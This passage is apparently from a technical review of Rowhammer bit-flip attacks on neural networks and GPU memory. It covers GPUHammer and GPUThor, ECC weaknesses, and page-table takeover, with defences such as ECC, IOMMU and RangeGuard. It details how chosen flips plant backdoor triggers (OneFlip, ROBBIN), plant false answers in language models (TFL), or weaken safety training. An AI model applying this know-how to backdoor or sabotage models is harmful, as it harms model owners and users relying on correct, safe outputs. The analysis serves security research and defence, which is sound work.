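Lin and colleagues tested control over bit position on real hardware with GPUHammer, their attack on an NVIDIA A6000 graphics card. Six of the eight weak cells they found in four memory banks flipped from 0 to 1. Their memory manager can place data in steps of 256 bytes, which is a whole number of weights, so they could move a different weight onto a weak cell without changing which bit position in the weight the cell held.

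They tried four of the cells on FP16 versions of the five ImageNet networks from the 2019 study, with 50 attempts for each cell and network. The table shows the worst result for each network, averaged over the five:

| Cell | Bit it hits in an FP16 weight | Accuracy before | Accuracy after the worst of 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | top exponent bit | 71.26% | 0.08% |
| D3 | top exponent bit | 71.26% | 0.09% |
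| B1 | lowest mantissa bit | 71.26% | 71.24% |
| B2 | a higher mantissa bit | 71.26% | 71.24% |

The fall from 80% to 0.02% that Lin and colleagues highlight is for ResNet50, the most accurate of the five.

To show how many attempts an attacker needs, Lin and colleagues also plot the largest RAD so far for cell D1, averaged over the five networks. It was 20% after two attempts and above 99% after eight. The average would be 20% if one network had collapsed and the others were unharmed. If the shares of vulnerable weights from 2019 applied, about 70% of the networks should have been damaged after two attempts, and nearly all of them after eight. The slow start may be chance, as there are only five networks. Fewer weights may also be vulnerable in FP16, where the flip multiplies them by 65,536 instead of 2^128.

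An attacker can succeed with so few weak cells because they can move the data. Suppose all six of the 0-to-1 cells had been at random positions under the weights of one FP16 network, and the attacker couldn't move anything. With the 2019 shares, the chance of damage would have been about 16%. Hammering again wouldn't have helped much, because the same cells tend to flip each time. Moving the weights gives the attacker another chance to do damage with the same cell.

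#### Luck and assumptions

However, the attacker doesn't choose the bit position, which is a fixed property of the cell. Lin and colleagues were somewhat lucky that two of their six cells matched the top exponent bit of an FP16 weight. Only one in 16 would match if the cells were spread evenly over the bit positions. All six were at two of the eight positions within a byte, and one of those is the top exponent bit's position in its byte.

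In FP32, unlike in FP16, none of the flips matched the top exponent bit. The two cells that destroyed the FP16 networks would hit the middle of the mantissa in an FP32 weight and change the weight by at most 0.2%.

Lin and colleagues think that profiling more banks would probably find a suitable cell. They found 1.5 cells per bank that flip from 0 to 1, and each bank took 30 hours to profile. If one such cell in 32 is suitable, the search would take nearly four weeks on average. It would take about a week if other cells cluster at the same two positions within a byte. Later attacks produce more flips, and *GPUThor* reports 34 times as many for one of them.

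The attacker needs no knowledge of the weights, but the attack works only if several conditions hold. The memory manager must reuse freed memory immediately, the attacker and the victim must take turns on the same card, their data must share a memory bank, and error correction must be off.

The same search found no flips on two other NVIDIA cards, an A100 and an RTX 3080. It is also less certain how many attempts an attacker would get outside the laboratory. Lin and colleagues could move the victim's data 50 times in about half an hour, but a real attacker would presumably have to wait for the victim to load the model again.

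### Attackers without the data or all the weights

The choice of weight matters most in 8-bit models, and attacks differ in how much the attacker must know to choose well. The progressive bit search of Rakin and colleagues uses all the weights and a small batch of images. Later studies removed some of these requirements but still let the attacker flip exactly the bits they want.

Ghavami, Sadati and colleagues (2021), in *BDFA*, attacked networks without using the images. The word "blind" in the title refers only to the data, and the attacker knows every weight. Batch normalization layers store averages of the values that passed through them in training, so the attacker can generate artificial images that produce similar averages and run the search on those. In an 8-bit ResNet50 trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, four flips reduced accuracy from 75.96% to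 13.94%.

They also compared the results after 30 flips with those of a search that had real images:

| Network and task | Accuracy before | Artificial images | Real images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, CIFAR-100 | 76.0% | 3.6% | 3.9% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-100 | 72.3% | 11.1% | 5.8% |
| ResNet50, CIFAR10 | 94.6% | 15.1% | 10.1% |
| VGG16, CIFAR10 | 93.1% | 24.3% | 11.5% |

Real images helped the attacker in three of the four cases, but the networks were badly damaged with or without them. Keeping the data private is therefore a weak defence if the attacker has the weights.

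The sign-bit attack of Galil and colleagues needs no images, real or artificial. It selects weights by their size. In convolutional networks, it flips at most one sign per kernel, a small block of weights that detects one feature, so that the flips don't cancel each other out. The attacker must still read the weights to find the large ones, although Galil and colleagues describe the attack as needing no "prior knowledge".

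#### Guessing the missing weights

An attacker may also have only some of the weights. Rowhammer can leak data as well as corrupt it, but the leak is slow and incomplete. *A Semi Black-Box Adversarial Bit-Flip Attack with Limited DNN Model Information* (Ghavami, Sadati and colleagues, 2024) tests how well an attacker can do with a partial copy. Its attack, B3FA, fills in the missing bits of each weight with the values that bring it closest to zero, since most weights are small. It then picks large weights in the parts of the network where the weights are largest relative to their number. The attack needs no images.

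These are its results on 8-bit networks trained on CIFAR-100:

| Network | Share recovered | Chosen flips | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 80% | 20 | 69.84% | about 9% |
| MobileNetV2 | 60% | 20 | 69.84% | about 50% |
| MobileNetV2 | 60% | 100 | 69.84% | about 8% |
| ResNet50 | 60% | 100 | 75.96% | about 40% |

The attack weakens gradually as the attacker knows less, and more flips can make up for the lost knowledge. In MobileNetV2, 100 flips with 60% of the information did about as much damage as 20 flips with 80%. The larger ResNet50 held up better. Ghavami and colleagues say this is because the same recovery rate leaves more wrong guesses in a larger network.

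The B3FA paper also reports that progressive bit search fails on partial copies of a network. With 90% of a ResNet50 recovered, progressive bit search lowered accuracy by at most two percentage points after 100 flips, while B3FA lowered it by 44 points after 20. But the comparison isn't fair, because the gaps were filled with random bits for progressive bit search and with near-zero guesses for B3FA. Setting a tenth of the bits at random would give many small weights large wrong values, so progressive bit search was working on a badly damaged copy. It might have done much better with the same guesses.

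Recovering 60% of a model still gives an attacker a big advantage over a blind one, who knows nothing about the model and can't aim the faults. Recovery also takes time, about twice as long for 90% of the model as for 70%. For language models, *Invisible Hands* (2025) proposes an attack that needs no weights, gradients or data, partly because calculating gradients for billions of weights takes so much computing power.

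### Public layers in private models

Some private classifiers reuse the early layers of a public network, so an attacker can download those layers' weights. Hong and colleagues found that the vulnerable weights in those layers stay vulnerable in the new classifier.

The shared layers can also let the attacker control where the flip lands, because memory deduplication merges the attacker's and victim's identical pages from those layers. An ordinary write to a merged page makes the system separate the copies again, but a Rowhammer flip isn't a write, so the victim reads the corrupted page too.

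Hong and colleagues' hammering counts imply that such an attacker would need a median of about 13 seconds to find a usable weak cell, and about 16 minutes on the worst of the 12 memory setups. The search depends on the memory chip and hardly at all on the network. The counts were the same for all five ImageNet networks because a 4 KiB page has only 1,024 places for a 32-bit weight, and each network has far more vulnerable weights than that, so the attacker can find one to fit almost any suitable cell.

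This method stops working if the cloud provider turns off deduplication. It should also fail if the developer retrains every layer, even slightly, or converts the weights to another format, because the pages would no longer be identical. The attacker would still know roughly which weights are vulnerable, but would need another way to place them on a weak cell.

### Flips in compiled models

All of these attacks corrupt a model's parameters, but Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Compiled Models, Built-In Exploits*, attacked the program that does the calculations. Frameworks such as PyTorch read a network's structure while running it, but a compiler can turn the network into a stand-alone program with the structure written into the machine code. That code depends much more on the network's architecture, which is often public, than on its weights.

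Chen and colleagues flipped bits in the code of 16 compiled networks and counted a bit as damaging only if flipping it left the program running but made the network useless. For classifiers, "useless" meant accuracy no better than guessing, a much stricter test than a RAD above 0.1. About 2% of the code bits met this test, ranging from 0.5% in one 8-bit classifier to 7.5% in an image generator.

For example, a flip can change a comparison so that every thread skips its share of the work, or make all threads write their results to the same place. Neither fault depends on the values of the weights, so using integer weights doesn't prevent such faults. The compiled 8-bit networks each had more than 10,000 damaging bits.

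The attacker in this study knows the architecture and the compiler but has neither the weights nor the training data. The attacker trains ten networks of the same architecture on random noise, compiles them, and looks for bits that are damaging in all ten. About 70% of these bits are also damaging in the victim's program, compared with about 2% of bits picked at random. This 35-fold improvement is close to the gain from controlling bit position in VGG16.

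Chen and colleagues then attacked nine of the programs five times each on a machine with DDR4 memory. In a 256 MB region, they had found 17,366 weak cells, about half of which flipped from 0 to 1. This gave them plenty of cells to match to the bits they wanted to flip. The attack needed 1.4 flips on average, as a 70% success rate per flip predicts. The first flip was enough in 71.1% of the runs, and no run crashed the program. Preparation took an average of 41.4 hours per program, but one search works for every network with the same architecture and compiler.

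This attacker has full control over where the flip lands and lacks only the weights. A blind attacker gains much less from vulnerable code because the code is small. The compiled FP32 ResNet50 for CIFAR10 has 8,091 damaging code bits and about 750 million weight bits, so a random flip has about a one in 93,000 chance of hitting a damaging code bit. A random flip is far more likely to hit a damaging weight bit, with a chance of about one in 67 in the ImageNet version.

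For the 8-bit ResNet50, the chance of hitting a damaging code bit is about one in 12,000, similar to the one in 17,000 that Abumandour's results imply for the high-precision values of such a network. A blind attacker would need about 8,000 flips for an even chance of destroying the model through its code, and some of those flips would probably crash the program first.

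## Which harms are out of a blind attacker's reach?

Most of the damage covered so far makes the model worse at everything or stops it from working. Some attackers instead want a single wrong answer from a model that otherwise behaves normally, because an obvious failure would prompt the operator to reload it. Far fewer bits are useful for this kind of attack.

### One chosen mistake

Hong and colleagues took one image from each category for three of their small FP32 classifiers and counted the bits whose flip would move that image into a particular other category while keeping the model's RAD below 0.05. In the basic MNIST model, flipping any one of 141 bits, about 0.02% of the total, turns the chosen 4 into a 6. In the same model, 11,019 bits, about 1.6%, cause general damage when flipped.

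| Model | Chosen mistake | Bits that cause it | Share of all bits | Damaging bits per such bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic MNIST model | 6 read as 0 | 209 | 0.030% | 53 |
| Basic MNIST model | 4 read as 6 | 141 | 0.020% | 78 |
| AlexNet (CIFAR10) | category 6 labelled 3 | about 8,000 | 0.010% | 148 |
| AlexNet (CIFAR10) | category 2 labelled 3 | about 6,000 | 0.007% | 198 |
| AlexNet (CIFAR10) | category 3 labelled 6 | about 3,000 | 0.004% | 395 |

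Hong and colleagues single out these pairs as especially vulnerable, so most other mistakes are probably rarer still.

The last column matters most to a blind attacker, because flips accumulate. For a 50% chance of hitting one of the 141 bits, the attacker needs about 3,400 random flips, which would also hit about 54 damaging bits. If the attacker stops at the first flip that hits either kind of bit, the chance that it causes the chosen mistake is 141 in 11,160, or 1.3%. For the three AlexNet mistakes, the chance is between 0.25% and 0.7%.

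A blind attacker could try again each time the operator reloads the model. But on average, the attacker would cause general damage to the MNIST model 78 times before producing the chosen mistake, and each time the model would lose more than a tenth of its accuracy. Few operators would keep reloading it without looking for the cause.

### What chosen flips can do

In an 8-bit model, no single bit flip changes a weight by much, so precise attackers usually combine several. In *Targeted Attack Against Deep Neural Networks via Flipping Limited Weight Bits*, Bai, Wu and colleagues (2021) made an 8-bit ResNet-18 classify a chosen ImageNet photograph as a chosen wrong category. The attack always worked, took 7.37 flips on average, and lowered accuracy on other images by only 0.09%.

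An attack that makes a network mislabel one chosen photograph can change only the last-layer weights that score the photograph's correct category and the target category. The attacker searches for a small set of bit flips that makes the target category score higher than the correct one without changing the labels the network gives to a sample of other images. In ResNet-18, each category has 512 of these weights, so the two categories account for 8,192 of the network's roughly 93.5 million bits. The chance that seven random flips all land in those 8,192 bits is about 4 × 10^−29, and the chance that they hit the right seven is smaller still.

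#### A hidden trigger from one flip

Other attackers want a backdoor. A model with a backdoor works normally until its input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, and then gives the answer the attacker chose. Li, Meng and colleagues showed in *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* (2025) that flipping a single bit can create a backdoor in an FP32 classifier.

The OneFlip attack avoids the top exponent bit because flipping it would ruin the model. It searches the final layer for a positive weight with exactly one 0 among its other seven exponent bits. Changing that 0 to 1 raises the weight to between 1 and 2. For example, 0.75 has the exponent bits 01111110, and flipping the last of these doubles the weight to 1.5. A change this small can leave the model's labels for nearly all ordinary images unchanged.

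The attacker then computes a faint pattern, called the trigger, that makes the neuron feeding this weight respond much more strongly. If the neuron's output rises from 0.1 to 10, the weight adds 15 to the target category's score, which is usually enough to make it the highest. Over four image tasks, the trigger worked on 99.6% of images on average, and accuracy on images without it fell by only 0.06%.

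Suitable bits are rare. In the ResNet-18 that Li and colleagues trained on CIFAR10, 789 of the 5,120 final-layer weights have the right exponent pattern, and each has one bit to flip. The network has about 11 million 32-bit weights, so a random flip hits one of these bits about once in 450,000 attempts. Some of the 789 would fail the later checks for accuracy and trigger success.

Even after hitting a suitable bit, an attacker needs the matching trigger. On CIFAR10, the flip alone sent 10.2% of images to the target category, about what chance would give with ten categories. The trigger alone sent 14.3%, and the two together sent 99.96%. Each trigger works through one neuron, so a blind attacker wouldn't know which trigger to use. With a copy of the model, they could prepare a trigger for each of the 512 neurons that feed the final layer and try them all, but this wouldn't improve the odds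 of hitting a suitable bit.

Li and colleagues consider the practical risk low even for a precise attacker, who needs the model's weights and a program running on the same machine.

#### False answers from language models

*TFL* (Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan, 2026) used chosen bit flips to make language models give false answers to particular questions. After one flip, Qwen3-8B named William Henry Harrison as the first president of the United States. Making it name Mount Chimborazo as the highest mountain took three. Answers unrelated to the question took more flips: eight for "Sakiko" as the president, 14 for "Mount Anon" as the mountain, and 32 for both together. The paper reports only the flips that its search selected, not how many other bits would work, so a blind attacker's odds are unknown.

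The side effects were larger than in the image classifiers. After 13 flips, an 8-bit Llama 3.1 8B answered 36% of the TriviaQA general-knowledge questions correctly. A different attack in the same comparison left it at 61% after 50 flips, so the undamaged model presumably scored at least about that. The flips that produced the two false answers therefore also seem to have removed a good deal of the model's other knowledge.

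Even this much stealth required the search to score each candidate flip on unrelated material as well as on the target questions. When Guo and colleagues removed that check and searched all layers of a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, 50 flips failed to plant the answers and reduced the model's accuracy on school mathematics to 4%. With the check, nine flips planted both answers and left accuracy at 62%. An attacker can also choose flips that weaken a language model's safety training, so that it complies with requests it would normally refuse.

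### Can real memory supply the chosen flips?

Bai and colleagues assume that the attacker can flip any bit in memory. Tol, Islam and colleagues tested that assumption on real chips in *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models* (2023). When they hammered 128 MB of DDR3 memory, only 0.036% of the cells flipped.

To flip a chosen bit, the attacker needs a 4 KB page of memory with a weak cell in exactly the right position. If each page has n weak cells among its S = 32,768 bits, the chance that at least one of N pages has weak cells at k chosen positions is roughly

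1 − (1 − (n/S)^k)^N

This simplified version ignores the direction of the flips. With 34 weak cells per page and 32,768 pages to choose from, the attacker almost certainly finds a match for one bit. The chance falls to 3% for two bits in the same page and 0.003% for three. These figures are probably too high, because the flips that Tol and colleagues found average only about 12 per page. With 12 weak cells per page, the chance for two bits is about 0.4%.

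Most earlier backdoor attacks ignored this limit. One of them needed 44 chosen bit flips in an 8-bit ResNet-20, and in simulation its trigger worked on 95.4% of images. When Tol and colleagues kept only the flips that their memory hardware could produce, one of the 44 remained and the trigger worked on 4.7% of images.

One attack needs at most one flip per page, and its trigger is optimized together with the flips. With ten flips in ten pages of real memory, the trigger worked on 92.7% of images, while accuracy fell from 91.8% to 89.0%. The scarcity of weak cells therefore rules out attacks that need several flips in one page, but not attacks that spread their flips across pages or need only one.

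#### The flips that nobody wanted

Hammering a page can flip all its weak cells, including those the attacker has no use for. Tol and colleagues found that the average number of flips per page ranged from 2 to 109 across six DDR4 chips. By hammering seven rows at a time instead of 15, they reduced the unwanted flips to about four per page, a number they considered nearly harmless in 8-bit weights.

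Unwanted flips are more dangerous in FP32. In the CIFAR10 version of AlexNet, each random flip has a 1.48% chance of causing damage. At that rate, the model would escape damage 97% of the time with two unwanted flips, but only 22% of the time with 100.

*ROBBIN* (Roy, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested OneFlip on three DDR4 memory modules and counted every flip the hammering caused. The team hammered each page for 500 refresh cycles, about half a minute at the standard 64 milliseconds per cycle. With shorter hammering, the number of flips varied more between attempts.

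| Network and module | Accuracy before | Accuracy after OneFlip | Trigger success |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, Micron | 90.2% | 77.7% | 83.2% |
| ResNet-20, Samsung | 90.2% | 64.2% | 66.7% |
| VGG-16, SK Hynix | 93.3% | 75.2% | 77.3% |
| VGG-16, Micron | 93.3% | 52.5% | 85.6% |
| VGG-16, Samsung | 93.3% | 66.7% | 70.1% |

A backdoor that lowers accuracy from 93% to 53% is no longer hidden. OneFlip did well only with ResNet-20 on the SK Hynix module, which had the fewest weak cells. The comparison may understate OneFlip's trigger success, because Roy and colleagues used the same trigger size and position for every attack, while OneFlip normally optimizes the position. But the trigger can't explain the loss of accuracy on ordinary images, so the extra flips must have caused most of it.

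The results for 8-bit weights are mixed. When Roy and colleagues ran Tol and colleagues' attack on ResNet-20, average accuracy fell from 90.7% to 80.4%, which suggests that the extra flips did damage. On VGG-16, accuracy stayed at about 92%, but the trigger worked on only about 63% of images. The extra flips probably didn't cause this low success rate, because it was almost the same on all three modules even though the number of flips ranged from 539 to 3,409.

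### Planning around the chip's flips

ROBBIN, the attack that Roy and colleagues propose, uses the unwanted flips. The attacker starts with a map of the chip's weak cells. For each promising page of the model, the attacker shortlists about 20 memory pages with weak cells and tests each one by applying all its recorded flips to a private copy of the model. The attacker then chooses the memory page that most improves the trigger's success without lowering accuracy too far. If none helps, the attacker stores that part of the model on a page without weak cells.

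On all three modules, the trigger worked on close to 90% of images while accuracy remained above 83%, for both networks and both number formats. The flips account for only part of that success rate, because the trigger is a patch that covers about a tenth of the image, and without any flips it already worked on 49% of images in the FP32 ResNet-20 and 62% in the 8-bit version. The attack also lowered the accuracy of the FP32 ResNet-20 from 90% to about 85%. That drop is slightly larger than the RAD of 0.05 that Hong and colleagues allowed, and an operator who regularly tests the model might notice it.

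Roy and colleagues also tried placing the model's pages on weak memory pages at random, which is the closest their study comes to a blind attack. The trigger's success rate could not exceed 50% without reducing the model's ordinary accuracy. The patch succeeds about that often without any bit flips, so the random flips seem to have contributed little or nothing to the backdoor.

The memory is equally imprecise in both cases. With ROBBIN, the attacker can't prevent the unwanted flips but knows in advance where they will occur and can test them on a copy of the model. Imprecise hardware therefore protects against hidden harm only if the attacker lacks the chip's flip map, the model's weights or control over where the system stores them.

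Controlling only the bit position, as in GPUHammer, doesn't help an attacker much in causing hidden harm. The GPUHammer cells that did damage flipped the top exponent bit, which OneFlip avoids.

A blind attacker can still cause hidden harm by accident. In Rubey and colleagues' tests, a random fault made an agent easier to hijack without affecting its ordinary work. But a blind attacker couldn't aim for that result and would need to test the agent to discover it.

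A defender can also use the chip's flip map. When Roy and colleagues kept ResNet-20 off all the known weak pages of the Micron module, accuracy returned to 91% and the trigger worked no better than it does without flips. This defence would bar the model from 7% of the memory on the SK Hynix module, 37% on the Micron and 61% on the Samsung.

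## Can enough flips get through the memory of real machines?

A blind attacker who only wants general damage needs a few dozen random bit flips in the weights of a floating-point classifier, and usually far more in an 8-bit model. Whether the attacker can cause that many in real memory depends on the chips and on whether the machine checks the data it reads for errors.

### One, two or three flips in the same word

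Many servers and workstation graphics cards support error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra check bits alongside each small block of data, called a word. Each check bit records whether a certain set of the data bits contains an odd or even number of ones. When the machine reads the word, it recalculates the check bits and compares them with the stored values. Every data bit belongs to a different combination of sets, so after a single flip the pattern of mismatches shows which bit changed, and the machine flips it back.

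The usual error-correcting code can correct one flip per word and detect two. In a common design, every bit affects an odd number of check bits, so one flip causes an odd number of mismatches. Two flips cause an even number, so the machine can detect the error but can't tell which bits to repair. Three flips cause an odd number again, and the mismatches can be the same ones that a single flip of a fourth bit would cause. The machine then flips the fourth bit, which was correct, and records a successful correction.

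| Flips in one word | What ECC does | Effect on a model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | corrects it | none |
| 2 | detects the error but can't repair it | the program or the whole card stops |
| 3 | may "correct" a healthy bit | four wrong bits and no alarm |

NVIDIA doesn't publish its error-correcting code. *GPUThor* infers from the A6000 card's behaviour under attack that it stores one byte of check bits for every 16 bytes of data, which can hold eight 16-bit weights. A textbook code needs nine check bits to distinguish every double flip from a single one in that much data, so if the inference is right, NVIDIA's code must treat some double flips as single ones.

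A blind attacker can't choose which words receive several flips. If flips land independently and a word receives λ of them on average, where λ is small, then the shares of words with one, two and three flips are roughly

λ, λ²/2 and λ³/6

On the A5000, the most vulnerable card in the *GPUThor* tests, λ is about 0.0056. Out of a million words, about 5,600 would contain one flip and 16 would contain two, but only one word in 34 million would contain three. The attack would therefore most often lead to a correction, less often to a halt, and much more rarely to silent damage.

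### Attacks on graphics cards since 2025

After the GPUHammer attack of July 2025, NVIDIA advised customers to enable ECC on workstation and data-centre products from seven families, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*. The GDDRHammer, GeForge and GPUBreach attacks followed in April 2026, and GPUThor in August.

The table shows the flip counts that *GPUThor* gives for the A6000 with ECC off. The last column uses λ²/2 to estimate how many words on the whole 48 GB card would contain two flips:

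| Attack | Published | Flips per GB | Expected double flips on the card |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | July 2025 | 16 | 0.0001 |
| GeForge | April 2026 | 18 | 0.0001 |
| GPUBreach | April 2026 | 45 | 0.0007 |
| GDDRHammer | April 2026 | 758 | 0.2 |
| GPUThor | August 2026 | 114,488 | about 4,700 |

NVIDIA's advice was sound for the first four attacks because they would rarely have put two flips in the same word. GPUThor produces about 150 times as many flips as GDDRHammer. The number of words with two flips grows with the square of the flip rate, so GPUThor should produce more than 20,000 times as many such words.

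The estimate fits the measurements well. In the four memory banks that the GPUThor team hammered on each card, they found 53 double flips on the A6000, where the formula predicts 49, and 306 on the A5000, where it predicts 265. They also found two triple flips on the A5000, where the formula predicts 0.5.

ECC only helps if it is on, but it slows some work by up to 10% and uses about 6% of the memory. *GPUBreach* (2026) reports that two cloud providers rented out A6000 and A4000 cards with ECC off by default. The GPUThor team rented their other three cards from a provider that gave customers no way to turn it on, so those customers couldn't follow NVIDIA's advice to do so.

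### How many damaging flips unprotected memory supplies

GPUThor produced 72,768 to 377,552 flips per gigabyte on its four cards. A gigabyte holds about 8.6 billion bits, so these counts correspond to bit error rates of about 8 to 44 per million. The best DDR4 attack, at 550,000 flips per gigabyte, reaches 64 per million.

These rates are much lower than the 300 per million at which Liu and Chen's OPT-125M, with 8-bit integer weights, failed in 5.2% of random trials. If one fatal bit caused each of those failures, random flips at the A5000's rate would break the model in at most 0.8% of attempts, and flips at the A4000's rate would break it in about 0.15%.

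For a floating-point model, the supply is more than enough. The following estimate uses VGG16 in FP32 and assumes that:

- ECC is off, and the attacker can hammer every row that holds the model.
- Weak cells flip under real weights as readily as they did under the test patterns.
- One weak cell in four flips from 0 to 1. More than half of GPUThor's flips appeared in rows filled with ones, so they went from 1 to 0. The remainder could be of either kind, and the estimate counts half of it.
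- Each cell that flips from 0 to 1 has a 1.32% chance of lying under a damaging bit, as in the calculations based on Hong and colleagues' counts.

| Card | Flips per GB | Flips per million bits | Weak cells under VGG16 | Damaging flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A5000 | 377,552 | 44 | 195,000 | about 640 |
| A6000 | 114,488 | 13 | 59,000 | about 195 |
| A4500 | 75,024 | 9 | 39,000 | about 130 |
| A4000 | 72,768 | 8 | 37,500 | about 125 |

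The third assumption is the weakest. On one of the DDR3 setups that Tatar and colleagues tested, only 1.4% of flips went from 0 to 1. Even at that share, the model would receive about 36 damaging flips on the A5000 and seven on the A4000.

The attacker also needs to hammer only part of the model. About 210 weak cells give an even chance of damage, and that many lie under roughly 300 rows of weights on the A5000 or 1,500 on the A4000. The GPUThor tests took 24 hours for each bank of 32,768 rows. At that pace, hammering enough rows would take about 13 minutes on the A5000 and a little over an hour on the A4000.

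A language model in FP16 takes up more memory and so covers more weak cells. Phi-3.5-mini would cover about 810,000 of them on the A6000. If one cell in four flips from 0 to 1 and one in 40 of those flips does serious damage, there would be about 5,000 damaging flips. This estimate is rougher than the one for VGG16 because the one-in-40 figure comes from an average loss of accuracy, not a count of damaging bits.

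### What gets through when ECC is on

GPUThor could test ECC only on the A6000, which the team owned. Hammering four banks for about a day each produced 94 uncorrectable errors and one silent corruption, the result of a triple flip. The 94 errors are nearly twice the 53 double flips found with ECC off.

The team puts the rate at about one crash an hour and estimates one every 20 minutes for the A5000. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* instead reports a reset every two hours. It also says the researchers recorded 387 double flips with ECC on, but that figure is the total for all four cards with ECC off.

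One silent corruption is too few to establish a rate, but it allows a rough estimate. The corruption left four wrong bits in one word. If each wrong bit has a 1.32% chance of doing damage, the error has about a 5% chance of harming an FP32 classifier. For FP16, where top exponent bits are twice as common, the chance is about 10%. At one silent error per 94 crashes, the attacker would crash the card roughly 900 times before silently damaging an FP16 model once, and roughly 1,800 times for an FP32 model.

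The card wouldn't tolerate that many crashes. After each uncorrectable error, it replaces the affected row with a spare at the next reset. Each bank has eight spares, and the ninth error in a bank flags the card as defective. The A6000 reached that point within 18 hours. A total of 512 errors anywhere on the card also sets the flag.

The corrected errors give operators an earlier warning, because a blind attack causes hundreds of them for each crash. Operators can read the count with NVIDIA's standard monitoring tool, although *GPUThor* reports that the counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors.

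#### Crashing the card on purpose

An attacker who only wants to stop the model can do so by crashing it. On the four vulnerable cards, an uncorrectable error ends every program on the card, including programs that never used the faulty memory. The attacker can therefore cause the error in their own memory, which doesn't have to be near the model's weights.

GPUThor assumes that a cloud operator takes about 20 minutes to restore a crashed machine. With one crash an hour, the A6000 would be out of service for about 5.5 hours a day. This attack is fully blind, and ECC turns what might have been wrong answers into an outage. NVIDIA's server cards from the A100 onwards can confine the error to the program that triggered it, which should prevent this kind of attack on other users.

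### What a blind attacker still needs

To damage the weights, an attacker needs both a high flip rate and a way to run their own code on the card that holds the model. They can do this where a cloud provider lets several customers take turns on one card. The Next Web points out that an unshared card can also run untrusted code, for example from a downloaded software package.

The attacker's memory also has to be close to the victim's. In the GPUThor tests, most patterns produced flips no more than 15 row numbers away from the hammered row. If a model occupies one unbroken block of memory, an attacker with memory beside it can reach only the rows near its edges. To reach several hundred rows of weights, the attacker would have to work across many banks or get the system to place the attacker's memory between parts of the model. The flip counts above come from memory that the researchers controlled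 completely, so those counts don't show how often the attack would work against another customer.

Finally, the chips must be vulnerable to an attack that the attacker knows how to carry out. The published results for graphics cards divide as follows:

| Memory type | Cards with flips | Cards tested without flips |
|---|---|---|
| GDDR6 | RTX 3060, A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000 | A10, L4, L40, RTX 3080 (laptop), RTX Ada workstation cards |
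| GDDR6X | none | RTX 4090 |
| HBM | none | A30, A100 |

The entry for the RTX 3060 comes from HotHardware's *NVIDIA GPU Security Flaw*, which covers the attacks of April 2026. HotHardware also says that cards with the newer GDDR7 memory appear safe, but *GPUThor* tested no GDDR7 cards. Ordinary main memory is also vulnerable, with published attacks on DDR3, DDR4 and DDR5.

A card without published flips may still be vulnerable, because the number of flips found depends on the method used. The GPUThor team found 19 flips in four banks of their A4500 with the older GPUHammer method, and 18,756 on the same card with their own method.

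The negative results are also less conclusive than the positive ones. On each card where it found no flips, *GPUThor* searched the rows of one gigabyte of memory, using patterns developed for other cards. The paper suggests that these cards may have different built-in defences that require a more sophisticated attack, or may not be vulnerable at all. Memory type alone doesn't explain the difference, because the A10 had no flips despite using GDDR6 and a processor from the same family as the vulnerable cards.

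AMD's position is similar. In its December 2025 bulletin on GPUHammer, AMD lists its many products with GDDR6 memory and says that the ECC it supports for this memory will help protect against such flips. It reports no flips on any of these products.

The HBM result matters most for large models, because data-centre cards such as the A100 use HBM. No published attack has flipped bits in HBM from a program running on the card. Newer HBM3 and GDDR7 chips also have built-in ECC, which corrects single flips and hides them from researchers. *GPUThor* warns that several flips in one word could still get past the ECC.

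The GPUThor team plans to release its code on 15 November 2026, which will make it easier for others to test more cards and to repeat the attack.

### Flips that give control of the machine

The attacks of April 2026 targeted page tables rather than models. The graphics card uses these tables to find each program's data in physical memory. A flip in the right part of a page table entry can make the entry point to another page table. The attacker can then rewrite that table to read and write all the memory on the card.

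Attacks on a graphics card's memory can extend to the computer's main memory. A component called the IOMMU can restrict which parts of main memory the card may access. GDDRHammer and GeForge work only when the IOMMU is off, which is the default setting according to Schneier's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips*. GPUBreach gains full control of the computer even when the IOMMU is on.

These attacks don't need many flips, but the flips must be at particular positions. GPUThor reports that gaining control on the A6000 took 21.9 hours with the older GPUHammer method and 1.1 minutes with its own. With ECC off, its method took between 0.6 and 1.2 minutes on all four cards.

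ECC slows this attack but doesn't prevent it. On the A6000, finding usable double or triple flips took about four days, and the attack then took less than two minutes. Of the 94 uncorrectable errors, 26 were suitable. The card keeps running for about 10 milliseconds after an uncorrectable error, long enough for the attacker to use the corrupted page table and take over the computer if the IOMMU is off. The one silent corruption also worked with the IOMMU on, because it didn't crash the card.

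This is a worse threat to a model's owner than random damage, because an attacker who can write to all the memory on the card can copy the weights, find the most harmful bits and change exactly those, or replace the model entirely. Gaining this control takes about a minute on an unprotected A4000, whereas random flips need about an hour for an even chance of damaging VGG16, by the estimate above. The attacker's memory also doesn't have to be next to the model's. Someone who could carry out the blind attack would therefore seldom have a reason to.

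In an August notice relayed by OSG (2026), a consortium that pools computers for research, NVIDIA recommends combining ECC with the IOMMU and monitoring the error counts. OSG adds that ECC "should not be treated as a complete mitigation by itself" and that a driver update can't fully fix the problem.

### Error correction designed for model values

Ordinary ECC protects every bit equally, although most flips in a model's weights do no harm. In 2026, Ko, Yeon and colleagues proposed RangeGuard, an error correction scheme designed for the values in a model. It builds on their finding that only 0-to-1 flips in the exponent can cause errors of almost any size.

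Knowing what the bits mean can help protect them. Sixteen bytes of memory hold eight BF16 weights, each with one top exponent bit. The eight check bits that NVIDIA appears to use for those 16 bytes could instead store a second copy of each top exponent bit. If the two copies differed, the machine could set the bit to 0, its correct value in nearly every trained weight. Two or three flips elsewhere in the word would defeat ordinary ECC but wouldn't affect this check.

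That scheme is only an illustration, and it would leave the other exponent bits unprotected. Any code that favours the most significant bits of a weight also depends on identifying which memory holds weights. Page tables share the same chips and would still need protection for every bit, because an attacker can exploit a flip in any of the 25 bits that hold an entry's physical address.

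## What do accidental faults in deployed systems show?

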